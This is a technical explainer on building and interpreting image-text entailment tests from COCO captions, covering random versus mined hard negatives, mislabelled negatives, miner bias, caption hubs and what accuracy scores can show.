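# Image-Text Entailment as a Test of Cross-Modal Alignment: Caption Positives, Random Negatives and Mined Hard Negatives

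## Deciding whether a caption is true of an image

Image-text entailment is the task of deciding whether a sentence is true of an image. Researchers in computer vision and natural language processing use it to test whether a model connects what it extracts from pictures with what it extracts from words, and whether it does so for a whole scene or only for the objects in it. Dataset builders usually start with photographs that people have already captioned, so they need to write little new text. They treat each photograph's own captions as true of it and use captions from other photographs as false ones. A model's score depends heavily on which captions they borrow.

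In an invented example, a photograph shows a woman at a table making the first cut into a white cake with a knife. It has five captions.

| Caption | Origin | Answer the dataset expects | True of the photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is cutting a cake at a table. | this photograph (positive) | yes | yes |
| A lady slices a white cake with a large knife. | this photograph (positive) | yes | yes |
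| Two giraffes are standing next to a tall tree. | another photograph, drawn at random (random negative) | no | no |
| A woman is serving slices of cake at a table. | another photograph, chosen for its similarity to the first caption (mined negative) | no | no |
| A person is holding a knife next to a cake. | another photograph (mislabelled negative) | no | yes |

The caption in the last row was written for a different image, so the dataset labels it false for this one, even though it fits.

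### Entailment, with a sentence or an image as premise

The idea of entailment comes from the study of sentences, where a premise P entails a hypothesis H when H follows from P. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (Vu, Greco and colleagues, 2018) gives both a strict and a loose definition. For logicians, P entails H if and only if H is true in every possible world in which P is true. Many dataset builders use the looser definition, in which P entails H if a person who read P would typically infer that H is most likely true. "People trying to get warm in front of a chimney" entails "People trying to get warm at home" only on the loose definition, because the people could be in a pub.

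The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs, follows the loose reading. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues describe how they built it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers described animals outdoors (true), puppies running to catch a stick (possibly true) and pets sitting on a couch (false). Tying both sentences to one photograph also eased an old difficulty in deciding whether two sentences contradict each other, since "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both concern the same boat.

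When the premise and hypothesis both describe a photograph, the photograph can replace the premise. Logicians evaluate a sentence against a model, a structure that lists the individuals in a situation and the predicates that hold of them. Schlangen (2019), in *Natural Language Semantics With Pictures*, treats a photograph as such a model. On this view, a sentence is true of an image if and only if the image depicts a situation of the type the sentence describes.

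*Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) presents SNLI-VE, a dataset that replaces each text premise in SNLI with the photograph it originally captioned. The photographs come from Flickr30k, a collection of 31,783 pictures of everyday activities. Each pair of an image i and a hypothesis h has one of three labels. The last column shows how each label maps to a binary task.

| Label | In symbols | In words | Binary answer |
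|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | i ⊨ h | the image gives enough evidence to conclude that h is true | yes |
| neutral | i ⊭ h and i ⊭ ¬h | the image gives too little evidence either way | no |
| contradiction | i ⊨ ¬h | the image gives enough evidence to conclude that h is false | no |

In a binary task, the only question is whether i ⊨ h. The answer "no" (i ⊭ h) covers both lower rows. The neutral row is included by definition, and the contradiction row is included because no photograph supports both a sentence and its negation. Bowman and colleagues made the same reduction for sentence pairs when they tested older two-class systems, and a system that always answered "no" would have been 66% accurate. The figure would be almost the same on the SNLI-VE test set, where 11,928 of the 17,901 items are neutral or contradictory. Two-way accuracy therefore means little without knowing the share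 of items for which "yes" is correct.

The merger also gives the same answer, "no", to two different kinds of failure. Of the woman with the cake, "she is asleep" is plainly false, while "she is celebrating her birthday" may well be true, but the photograph cannot settle it. The second case could not arise in a logician's complete model, where every sentence is either true or false. A photograph shows one moment from one angle and leaves many sentences undecided, which is why SNLI-VE needs a neutral label.

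Neutral is also the label on which people agree least. In SNLI, agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The gap was wider in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017), where annotators read four captions of a scene and judged a fifth sentence. Only about two in five annotators chose neutral on neutral items, while about four in five chose the correct label on entailment and contradiction items. A binary task removes the disagreements between neutral and contradiction, but those between neutral and entailment still affect whether the right answer is yes or no.

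Labels that people assigned without seeing the image may also be wrong for it. In an earlier paper on the dataset, *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2018) argued that entailment labels still hold when the image replaces the caption, because the image entails its caption and the caption entails the hypothesis. This argument doesn't extend to neutral labels. Vu and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 527 SNLI test pairs with the images in view. About 1% of the entailment and contradiction labels went from right to wrong, compared with 31% of the neutral ones. Xie and colleagues cited that study and considered such changes tolerable, which seems generous for a three-way task. A binary task is less affected, because a neutral hypothesis that turns out to be false of the image is still correctly labelled "no". Only those that turn out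 to be true become mislabelled negatives.

### COCO captions

The binary task usually draws on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft dataset of everyday photographs from Flickr. The collectors searched for pairs of 80 object categories, together with types of scene, to get several objects in their natural surroundings. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, then had crowd workers write five independent captions for each picture. The training and validation sets contain 616,435 captions of 123,287 photographs. The instructions asked workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and to leave out unimportant details, what might have happened before or afterwards, what a person might be saying, and proper names.

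These rules produce short, literal and selective sentences. Chun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, attribute the selectivity to the writer, who chooses what to report, whereas a camera records everything in front of it. Chen and colleagues estimated, for each word, the probability that a writer uses it when what it describes is in the picture. The probability is high for "elephant" and low for "bright". Their model sets the probability of using a word for something absent to zero. So a word in a caption is good evidence that the thing is in the photograph, but a missing word is only weak evidence that the thing is absent. The first caption of the cake photograph does not mention a knife and the second does not mention a table, but both are true. van Miltenburg and Elliott (2017), in *Room for improvement in automatic image description*, use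 a matching standard of accuracy, under which a description must be congruent with the image but need not be complete or the best available.

Independent writers also sometimes disagree about the facts. Bernardi, Cakici and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Description Generation from Images*, a survey of the field, reprint the five captions of one COCO street scene. One writer describes a blue smart car parked in a parking lot, and another describes a small smart car driving in the city. The writers also describe the street differently, as wet, icy or covered in snow. A photograph's own captions are still very likely to be true of it, but the label "positive" means only that someone wrote the sentence about that picture, and nobody separately checked whether it was true.

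COCO captions also cover only part of an image's meaning, because the workers who wrote them were told to be objective and keep to what was clearly visible. *HL Dataset* (2023) went back to 14,997 COCO images with people in them and asked new workers where the picture was taken, what the subject was doing and why. A test on the original captions hardly covers the question of why.

### What a caption tests that an object label does not

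An object label indicates only whether something, such as a cake, is present. In the invented example, the label "cake" fits the true captions, the mined negative and the mislabelled one equally well, and so does the whole list *woman, cake, table*. To reject "A woman is serving slices of cake at a table", a system has to recognise what the woman is doing to the cake. The meaning of a whole scene consists of who or what is present, their properties, what they are doing, how they are related and where the scene takes place. Bernardi and colleagues argue that description is a far more comprehensive test than scoring a detector on a fixed set of classes, because a description can cover objects, their attributes, the kind of scene and the way people and things interact. They point out that running every available detector over a picture produces a long unstructured list of labels.

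Whether a caption tests all this depends on the alternative. Rejecting the giraffes takes no knowledge of cutting or serving. Schlangen noticed this when he looked for images that a given caption does not describe. An arbitrary image from the corpus will probably do, but there is "too good a chance" that it contains none of the things mentioned. When he chose similar images instead, those for a caption about a man standing in the snow with skis on included one of a man whose skis were off and another of a man on skis who was not standing.

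### From ranking to a choice between two

Researchers arrived at the yes/no question through ranking tasks. In 2013 Micah Hodosh, Peter Young and Julia Hockenmaier wanted to measure how well systems match images with sentences without grading the systems' prose, so they had every system rank the same pool of human captions for each image. In *Focused Evaluation for Image Description with Binary Forced-Choice Tasks*, Hodosh and Hockenmaier (2016) found that the pool could be too small to hold many interesting wrong captions, and that it could include captions of other images that described the given image equally well. They replaced the pool with a choice between one correct caption and one distractor, and designed each set of distractors to test a single thing. The ranking models they tried chose correctly 90 to 94% of the time when the distractor was a real caption about a similar person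 in another photograph. The same models scored 50 to 52%, about chance, when the distractor reversed the roles of two people, so that a little boy held and kissed a man instead of the other way round. FOIL-COCO (2017) applied the same idea to single words in COCO captions. In 2018 Vu and colleagues added photographs to the SNLI sentence pairs, and Xie and colleagues replaced the premise sentence with the photograph and called the task visual entailment. BISON (2019) returned to binary choice, but between two images for one caption. Binary choice is still the common format for fine-grained tests, as Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) describe in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*.

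A model can choose correctly between two captions and still fail a yes/no decision on one of them. Suppose it scores the cake photograph at 0.31 with the "cutting" caption and 0.29 with the "serving" one (invented numbers). It gets the forced choice right because the correct caption scores higher. A yes/no decision also needs a threshold, and at 0.25 the model accepts both captions, including the false one. Forced choice can also reward something other than truth. In one of the tasks that Hodosh and Hockenmaier built, the distractor was the opening phrase of a correct caption, such as "a tattooed man wearing overalls". Both captions are true of the picture, so a yes/no test would have to accept both, but the forced choice rewarded the system for preferring the fuller description.

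### Representations, models and two senses of alignment

Several kinds of model produce the scores. A representation is the set of numbers that a network computes internally from an input. An embedding is a representation that is a single fixed-length vector. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

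*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) describes a dual encoder as a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that matching pairs score high and mismatched pairs low. The score is the inner product of the image and text vectors, which equals their cosine when both have length 1. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example. A matching head is a small classifier on top of a network that processes image and text together, and it labels each pair as match or no match. It tends to be more accurate, but, as Chun and colleagues note, searching with it takes a lot of computation because every pair has to pass through the joint network. Some systems use both methods. BLIP-2, from Salesforce, finds candidates by comparing vectors and then reorders them with a matching head.

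A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and generates text, so one can ask it directly whether a sentence is true of an image. It can also produce embeddings. Beňová and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, to express an image or a caption "in one word" and used the last internal vector as the embedding. They then trained a light adapter on 10,000 COCO pairs to bring the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together.

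A trained probe is a small classifier that researchers fit on frozen representations, meaning the internal vectors of a model whose weights they don't change, to find out what can be read from them. (Beňová and colleagues use "probe" to mean a matching test with handcrafted negatives.) After training on many labelled pairs, a probe would take the vectors for the cake photograph and a caption and output yes or no.

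These differences in architecture matter because "cross-modal alignment" has two senses. In the geometric sense, an image and the sentences true of it have vectors that are close together in a shared space. In the other sense, the model correctly judges whether a given sentence is true of a given image. The two are easy to confuse in a dual encoder, which computes its verdict directly from the similarity of the vectors. But a matching head or a multimodal language model can judge a pair correctly even if its image and text vectors start out in unrelated spaces.

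A model can also place captions close to the right image without being able to tell which caption is true. A text encoder that ignores word order, for example, gives "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" the same vector, so no image can score one above the other and the model can only guess which is true. Trained probes complicate matters further, because a probe can learn its own mapping between two spaces that were never aligned. A high probe score would show that the frozen vectors hold enough information to tell true captions from false ones, but not whether the image and its captions were close together before the probe was trained.

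## Building the task from COCO captions

The procedure below gives every COCO image one true caption, one wrong caption drawn at random and one wrong caption chosen because it resembles the true one. This produces two versions of the task with the same images and positives but different negatives.

1. Split the images into training, validation and test sets. An image's captions go wherever the image goes.
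2. For each image i in a set, pick one of its captions, c, as the positive. The pair (i, c) gets the label "yes".
3. For the random negative, draw another image from the same set, then one of its captions. Pair that caption with i and label it "no".
4. For the mined negative, run every caption in the set through a text encoder and scale each vector to length 1.
5. Compute the cosine similarity of c to every other caption, and strike out the captions that belong to image i.
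6. Take the caption with the highest remaining similarity, c⁻, and label the pair (i, c⁻) "no".

Steps 4 to 6 compute c⁻ = argmax e(c)·e(c′), where e(c) is the unit vector of caption c and c′ ranges over all captions of images other than i.

Step 1 matters because the captions of one image paraphrase each other, so splitting by caption would put test photographs and paraphrases of the test sentences in the training set. Ding, Goodman and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Image and Text Simultaneously*, split by image for their COCO test of this kind. Even then, a pretrained model may already have been trained on the test images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *UNITER*, planned to test their model on several COCO-based tasks, each with its own split, so they removed every image that any of the tasks used for evaluation. They also removed 222 images that appear in Flickr30k, which they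 found by matching web addresses. Testers who don't control a model's training data can only flag the overlap, as Beňová and colleagues do for an embedding model whose training mix probably includes COCO.

In step 2, the positives can include every caption or only one per image. Ding and colleagues made each caption a separate positive, which gave them 574,315 test and training items from 114,800 images. Dutta and Kanungo (2026), in *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, used one caption per image for 5,000 Flickr30k photographs. They took the first caption for a fifth of the images, the second for another fifth, and so on, to even out differences in annotators' style.

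The similarities in the next table are invented for illustration. The two right-hand columns are for two captions of the cake photograph, either of which could be the positive.

| Candidate caption | Photograph | Similarity to "A woman is cutting a cake at a table." | Similarity to "A lady slices a white cake with a large knife." |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is cutting a cake at a table. | cake photograph | 1.00 | 0.80 |
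| A lady slices a white cake with a large knife. | cake photograph | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A woman is serving slices of cake at a table. | another | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| A person is holding a knife next to a cake. | another | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| A group of people sitting around a table. | another | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Two giraffes are standing next to a tall tree. | another | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With the first caption as the positive, the procedure excludes the top two rows and picks the serving caption, which scores 0.83 and is false of the photograph. With the second caption as the positive, the highest remaining score is 0.74, for the caption about a person holding a knife next to a cake. That caption is true of the photograph, so the dataset gains a mislabelled negative. The procedure can't distinguish these two cases because its only input is sentences. Skipping the exclusion in step 5 would be worse, because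 the procedure would then pick the caption scoring 0.80 in the second column and label one of the photograph's own captions false.

COCO's 2017 validation set has 5,000 images and 24,789 distinct captions. Comparing every caption with every other gives a matrix of about 614 million similarities, which is manageable. The training and validation sets together have more than 616,000 captions, which would give about 380 billion similarities, so a builder would compute them in blocks and keep only the few highest in each row.

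Ding and colleagues ran an early version of this on COCO. They wanted four wrong captions per image and expected random ones to be too easy. Adding random captions until the task became hard would have worn out the human raters whose scores they also wanted. So they found the 500 nearest captions to each positive with paragraph vectors, an older method for turning a passage of text into a vector. They then rescored these captions and kept the top four:

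score(c′, c) = 0 if BLEU(c′, c) ≥ 0.5, and otherwise 0.3 · cos(c′, c) + 0.7 · BLEU(c′, c).

BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many runs of one to four words two sentences share. The cutoff removes near-copies, which are common because so many COCO photographs show the same few kinds of scene, but it also removes some of the hardest wrong captions. In the running example, the serving caption has a BLEU of 0.38 against "A woman is cutting a cake at a table" and is kept. "A woman is cutting a pizza at a table" has a BLEU of 0.60 and is removed, although it is plainly false of the photograph and differs from the true caption by only one word.

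At least two of three human raters picked the original caption for 82.8% of a 1,000-item sample. The best model in the paper scored about 61%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Ding and colleagues suspected that some of the human errors arose because captions counted as wrong also fit the image.

### What the similarity compares

Caption similarity is the usual choice. Dutta and Kanungo argue that it yields images that are hard to tell apart *given the caption*, which is the difficulty they want to measure, and that people naturally use words to express how alike two pictures are. They acknowledge that an image whose caption is close to the query need not look like the right image to a given model.

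Caption similarity is also limited by what each caption leaves out. In the table, the knife caption has a similarity of only 0.68 to the first positive because that positive doesn't mention the knife. One way around this is to use all of an image's captions together. Hu, Misra and van der Maaten (2019), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)*, averaged the word vectors of every word in an image's captions and paired each image with its nearest neighbour. The average ignores word order, but that hardly matters for finding two pictures of roughly the same scene.

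Images can also be compared with each other. Schlangen, who had noted that a random image is often too easy a distractor, tried two measures of similarity. For visual similarity, he took the cosine between the vectors that VGG-19, an image classifier, produces for two photographs. For semantic similarity, he used COCO's object annotations to represent each image as a row of ones and zeros marking which object types it contains, then compressed the rows with a standard matrix factorisation before comparing them. The two measures fail in different ways. Visual similarity may return pictures that share colours and layout but little else, so a search on the cake photograph might return a woman wrapping a present on a white table. Semantic similarity returns pictures with the same objects, so a caption that does little more than name those objects will be true of both images.

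Schlangen ran into the second problem when he paired captions with other captions. Crowd workers rated how related two sentences were without seeing a picture, and he checked whether the ratings separated captions of the same image from captions of two semantically similar images. They did so for 63% of the pairs. He noted that some of the supposed mismatches seemed compatible. In one pair, the first caption described a man and woman standing while others watch a monitor, and the second described two people standing in a living room with Wii remotes.

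A builder can also control which part of the scene the two captions share. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) reuses distractors of this kind from Hodosh and Hockenmaier, which are real Flickr30k captions that share only the main person or only the scene with the correct description. Mining by whole-sentence similarity doesn't give this control. The mined caption may differ from the true one in the verb, a colour or the number of people, and the builder has to read it to find out which.

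The remaining option is to compare the image directly with the captions and take the wrong captions that score highest. Beňová and colleagues did this with six models, collected each model's top ten results, and had people or OpenAI's o3 model judge which were wrong. These negatives are the closest to what a search engine would have to handle. But the method needs a model that can already match images to sentences, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure.

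### The choice of miner

If the tested model also mines the negatives, the test selects for that model's errors. For a dual encoder this follows from simple geometry. Let v be the image vector, t the vector of the true caption and t′ the vector of the mined one, all of length 1. The model's scores for the two captions can differ by at most

|v·t − v·t′| ≤ ‖t − t′‖ = √(2 − 2 t·t′).

Mining with the model's own text encoder searches thousands of captions for the t′ that maximizes t·t′, which minimizes this ceiling. At t·t′ = 0.995, the two scores can't differ by more than 0.1, whatever the image. Of all the candidates, the mined caption therefore leaves this model the smallest possible margin for scoring the correct caption higher.

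Mining negatives with the model's image-caption scores makes the task even harder. The negative is then the highest-scoring wrong caption in the pool, so the model gets a forced choice right only if it scores the true caption above all the thousands of wrong ones.

This also distorts comparisons between models. Take two equally good models, A and B, and 100 images. Each model scores some wrong caption above the true one for 30 of the images, and on 10 of those B also prefers the particular caption that A ranks highest. If A mines the negatives, A gets 70 right and B gets 90. If B mines them, and the overlap is the same, the scores swap. (The numbers are invented, but the direction of the bias isn't.)

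Beňová and colleagues therefore treat a model's accuracy on its own mined negatives as "a lower reference point and not a test", and compare models on negatives that other models retrieved. This method is slightly biased in the opposite direction, because they kept only items outside the tested model's own top ten. A negative can therefore outrank the true item only when the true item is also outside the top ten. This bias seems much smaller than the one it replaces, though it favours models that already rank well.

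Dutta and Kanungo avoided the problem by mining with a general-purpose text encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, which they picked because it was separate from all four systems they tested. They still warn that choosing negatives by vector similarity may favour systems that work by comparing vectors. Even an independent miner affects which sentences count as similar, and repeating the test with a different kind of miner would show how much the results depend on that choice.

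### How near, how many, and who checks

The nearest caption is the hardest negative, but it is also the most likely to be true of the image. The hardest negative in the entire training set might even describe the image better than its own caption does. *VSE++* (Faghri, Fleet and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains on the hardest negative within each small random batch. Such a batch nearly always contains a hard negative but seldom one of the few most likely to be true of the image. In a batch of 128 pairs, each image is compared with 127 wrong captions. The chance that none of them belongs to the hardest tenth of the training set is 0.9¹²⁷, or less than two in a million. The chance that at least one belongs to the hardest thousandth is 1 − 0.999¹²⁷, or about 12%.

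The same method works for building a test. If the builder draws 128 of 25,000 candidate captions at random and takes the most similar of those, its average rank in the full list is about 190. Choosing from a fixed band, say ranks 11 to 50, avoids the top-ranked captions more directly. Either choice should lower the share of mislabelled negatives but make the test easier, and neither removes all of them. In the first column of the table, the caption at rank 2 is true of the photograph, although the caption at rank 1 is false.

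The right number of negatives per positive depends on the task format. Ding and colleagues used four and Dutta and Kanungo used 24, which suits a task where the system picks the best of several options. In a yes/no task with four negatives per positive, a system that always answers "no" scores 80%, compared with 50% when there is one negative per positive. Using several negatives makes the result depend less on any one caption, but the second, third and fourth nearest captions tend to be easier to reject than the nearest, so adding them makes the test less demanding. With several negatives, it makes sense to report accuracy on true and false pairs separately.

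Builders could use object annotations to filter the mined captions in two opposite ways. One is to accept a caption only if it mentions an object that is absent from the image. This makes the "no" label fairly safe, but it also means that a list of the objects in the picture is enough to reject the caption, which mining was meant to prevent. The other is to accept a caption only if its own photograph contains the same objects as the image. This leaves differences of action, property and relation, but lets through more captions that are true of the image. Both methods assume that any object the annotators didn't mark is absent, an assumption Schlangen calls unwarranted in general.

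Human annotators make a better filter, but they tend to favor longer captions. Hu and colleagues showed annotators two similar images along with the five captions of one of them, and asked them to pick a caption that described that image but not the other, or to say that there was none. Two more annotators then saw the chosen caption with both images, without knowing which was which, and the pair stayed in the dataset only if both matched the caption to the correct image alone. The resulting dataset, COCO-BISON, has 54,253 examples and covers about 95% of COCO's validation images. Annotators picked the longest of the five captions about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, presumably because longer captions contain more details that can distinguish two images.

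### Captions that keep coming back

"A group of people sitting around a table" is fairly similar to many other captions. If it is the nearest neighbour of 40 positives, it will appear in the dataset 40 times labelled "no" and once, with its own photograph, labelled "yes". A system that uses only the text can then answer "no" every time this caption appears and be right 40 times out of 41.

Retrieval researchers call such items hubs. In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define an item's k-occurrence as the number of times it appears among the k nearest neighbours of other items. Hubs have a far higher k-occurrence than the rest, while anti-hubs hardly ever appear. The researchers found both hubs and anti-hubs among the images that CLIP places near captions in a COCO-based test set. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) reports that every text-to-video search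 system it examined returned a few videos extremely often and others never, and it describes hubs as a general tendency of high-dimensional spaces. Neither paper measured captions near other captions, so how severe the problem is for a given miner on COCO remains an open question. The builder can easily check by counting how often each caption ranks first in the similarity matrix.

Counting also puts a limit on how much the wording can give away. Suppose each of N captions serves once as a positive, and the miner picks caption c as a negative n_c times, so that the n_c add up to N. A system that sees only the text does best by giving each caption its more frequent label, and so gets max(1, n_c) answers right for caption c. Now max(1, n_c) equals n_c, except where n_c is 0, when it is 1. Adding up over all captions and dividing by the 2N items gives

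best text-only accuracy = (1 + f₀) / 2,

where f₀ is the share of captions that the miner never picks. If hubs crowd out 60% of the captions, a text-only system could in principle reach 80% on a test where guessing gives 50%.

This formula also applies to random negatives. When the builder draws N of them with replacement, about 37% of captions are never drawn, so the ceiling is 68%. A random draw misses captions by chance, so a classifier that learns which ones were missed in one set gains no advantage on a new set. Whether a caption is a hub, however, probably depends on its wording. A classifier trained on mined negatives could learn that bland captions tend to be wrong and apply that to captions it has never seen.

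Using every caption equally often as a positive and as a negative fixes this, bringing f₀ to 0 and the ceiling down to 50%. Step 6 has to change, since each caption can no longer take its nearest neighbour. The builder instead chooses the one-to-one assignment of negatives to positives with the highest total similarity, still excluding captions of the same image. If the caption about the group around the table is the nearest neighbour of 40 positives, one of them gets it and the other 39 get slightly less similar captions. The assignment has to run separately within each split, so that no caption is a positive in the training set and a negative in the test set.

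*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced this idea, under the name Adversarial Matching, for multiple-choice questions about film scenes. It reuses each correct answer exactly three times as a wrong answer to other questions, so any given answer is right 25% of the time. The weight for giving answer r_j to question q_i is

W_ij = log P_rel(q_i, r_j) + λ log(1 − P_sim(r_i, r_j)).

P_rel estimates how relevant the answer is to the question. P_sim, which comes from a model trained on entailment and paraphrase data, estimates how close the answer is in meaning to the correct answer r_i. The factor λ sets the balance between them. The builders tuned it by giving crowd workers questions made at several settings and choosing one where people scored above 90%. A language model given only the answers scored 27.7% on the test set, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Given the questions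 too, but still no picture, it scored 53.9%. So equal use removes the cues in the answer alone but not those that come from combining it with the question. The caption task has no question, so a text-only baseline sees only the caption.

The P_sim term suggests a useful filter for captions too. If the true caption entails a candidate, so does the image, and the builder can drop that candidate. An entailment model would probably catch that "A lady slices a white cake with a large knife" more or less entails "A person is holding a knife next to a cake". It would have a harder time starting from "A woman is cutting a cake at a table", which doesn't mention the knife, so it would help to check the candidate against all five captions of the image. This won't settle every case. *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond* (2023) objects that the two scores in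 Adversarial Matching come from different models, that nobody has made their scales comparable, and that neither score is fine-grained enough to trust.

Another way to stop the wording from predicting the label is to keep the sentence and change the picture, as COCO-BISON does. If each of its examples is turned into two yes/no items, the same sentence appears once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", so a system that ignores the images scores exactly 50%.

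### Hard negatives in training

People who train models also look for similar wrong captions, and there the model's own errors are just what they want. The older loss that Faghri and colleagues started from adds up a penalty for every wrong caption in the batch whose score comes within a margin α of the true caption's score. They kept only the worst offender:

max over c′ of [α + s(i, c′) − s(i, c)]₊, plus the same term for wrong images,

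where s is the model's score for a pair and [x]₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Their reasoning was that many small violations can swamp one serious one in a sum, while a search succeeds or fails on the single closest wrong item. With their strongest image encoder, the share of COCO test images for which the model ranked a correct caption first rose from 56.0% to 64.6%. With a weaker encoder and one fixed crop per picture it barely moved, from 43.2% to 43.6%, so the benefit depended on the rest of the training set-up.

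UNITER, a network that processes image regions and words together, was too slow to score every pair. To fine-tune it for retrieval on COCO, Chen and colleagues stopped every 4,000 steps and used the current model to score 128 random images for each caption. They kept the 20 highest-scoring wrong captions for each image and the 20 highest-scoring wrong images for each caption. They then trained on each positive with two random negatives and two of these hard negatives. VSE++ and UNITER both select hard negatives with the model being trained, which is sensible during training but would be a mistake when building a test.

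In *Which Negatives Matter?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use caption similarity in training without selecting any negatives. They fine-tuned a CLIP-style model on long, detailed captions and found that the standard loss fell below 0.001 on 80% of the batches they measured within the first pass through the data, although the model still could not separate the few very similar captions that decide a search. Their method computes the similarity between all captions in the batch and adds half of it to each wrong caption's score during training. With the invented values from the table, this would add 0.02 to the giraffe caption's score and about 0.42 to the serving caption's, so the true caption has to outscore the serving caption by much more before the loss becomes small. Across four benchmarks, the method raised the share of searches that ranked the right item first by 2.5 to 4 percentage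 points over the best competing method.

Liu and colleagues take the similarity from the text encoder because the image-caption scores are wrong early in training. The same reasoning supports mining a test by caption similarity. However, a model fine-tuned in this way has been trained hardest on pairs that a text encoder scores as similar, and a test mined with a similar encoder would consist of the same kind of pairs.

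Other training methods now use a model to write the incorrect captions. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) prompts Alibaba's Qwen2-VL to write five plausible captions per image, each with at least one visible detail wrong, so the negatives are edited rather than mined.

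## What a score can show in principle

How much a correct answer proves depends on the knowledge needed to reach it. A caption is true of a photograph only if every detail fits, so a system can reject a caption as soon as it finds one wrong detail. Wrong details are much easier to detect in some captions than in others.

### What it takes to reject a wrong caption

The table lists six wrong captions for the photograph of the woman cutting a cake, along with the minimum a system would have to notice to reject each one.

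| Wrong caption | Enough to reject it | Does the list *woman, cake, table, knife* suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Two giraffes are standing next to a tall tree. | there are no giraffes | yes |
| A woman is cutting a pizza at a table. | there is no pizza | yes |
| A woman is serving slices of cake at a table. | the action | no |
| A woman is cutting a chocolate cake at a table. | an attribute, the colour of the cake | no |
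| A woman is standing on a table next to a cake. | a relation, where she is | no |
| Two women are cutting a cake at a table. | the count | no |

A system can tell the true caption from the giraffe caption by recognising one object, because the photograph contains a cake and only the true caption mentions one. Most random negatives are this easy. A text encoder might well pick the pizza caption as a mined negative, but a system that recognises food can easily reject it.

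The effect on the score is easy to work out. Take a system that can list the objects in a photograph and do nothing else. It accepts a caption if the photograph contains every object the caption names, and it guesses when it has to choose between two such captions. Let h be the share of negatives that name only objects in the photograph. In forced choice the system gets all the other items right and half of these, so it scores

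(1 − h) + h/2 = 1 − h/2.

In a yes/no task with equal numbers of true and false captions, a system that recognizes only objects accepts all the true captions and a share h of the false ones, so it scores 1 − h/2, as it does in forced choice. To take two invented values, the system scores 99% if h is 2%, as it might be for random negatives, and 80% if h is 40%. A score of 80% on the second test is therefore no evidence that a model recognizes anything but objects. With h still at 40%, a forced-choice score of 90% would mean that the model gets three quarters of the hard items right, assuming it makes no mistakes on the easy ones. Interpreting a score on mined negatives therefore requires at least a rough estimate of h, which means reading a sample of the negatives. Captions wrongly marked as false make the estimate less reliable, because a system loses points for accepting them.

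CLIP is close to this imaginary system. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested it on COCO's validation photographs with short prompts about one or two objects. For a prompt naming a single object, CLIP scored a photograph that contained the object above one that didn't 88% of the time. But adding "no" before the object hardly changed the order in which CLIP ranked the photographs (the rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means the same order), and neither did swapping "and" for "or". For two objects joined by "and", the score followed the average of the two separate scores (correlation 0.82) more closely than the lower of the two (0.74), although the lower one determines whether both objects are there. Photographs with both objects had the highest average score for only 60% of the object pairs.

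A scorer that pools evidence for objects in this way would do very well on random negatives. But the experiment tested logical words, and verbs such as "cutting" and "serving" carry more content than "and", so it doesn't settle how CLIP would score the serving caption.

### From one wrong caption to many

A two-way score could be used to estimate how often a model finds the true caption among many if the model's errors were independent. A model that prefers the true caption to one random wrong caption with probability p would then beat k wrong captions with probability p^k. For p = 0.98, that is about 0.82 for ten wrong captions and 0.13 for a hundred.

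The errors aren't independent, because some photographs are harder than others. Let u be the probability, for a given photograph, that its true caption beats one wrong caption drawn at random. The true caption then beats k independently drawn wrong captions with probability u^k. *Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) uses this law for image search, with a separate value of u for each query. But a test score is an average over photographs, and the average of u^k is not the k-th power of the average u. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) shows that, in general, the expected accuracy with k candidates (the true caption and k − 1 wrong ones) is the average of u^(k−1), which is the (k − 1)st moment of the distribution of u.

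Two models with the same 98% average can perform very differently in a search. A model that is always right on 90% of the photographs and has u = 0.8 on the other 10% still averages 98%. Against ten wrong captions it gets 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 91% right, instead of the 82% it would get if all photographs were equally hard, and even against thousands it stays at 90%. In general the result lies between p^k, when all photographs are equally hard, and p, when the model either always or never succeeds on a given photograph.

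Experiments by Beňová and colleagues support this. On SVO-Probes, a benchmark whose negatives change a subject, verb or object, CLIP ranked the right image above a random one 95.6% of the time. If such comparisons were independent, CLIP would rank the right image above ten random images at once 64% of the time. The six models actually ranked the right item above all ten random items 85 to 96% of the time, though this was measured on a subset of the queries.

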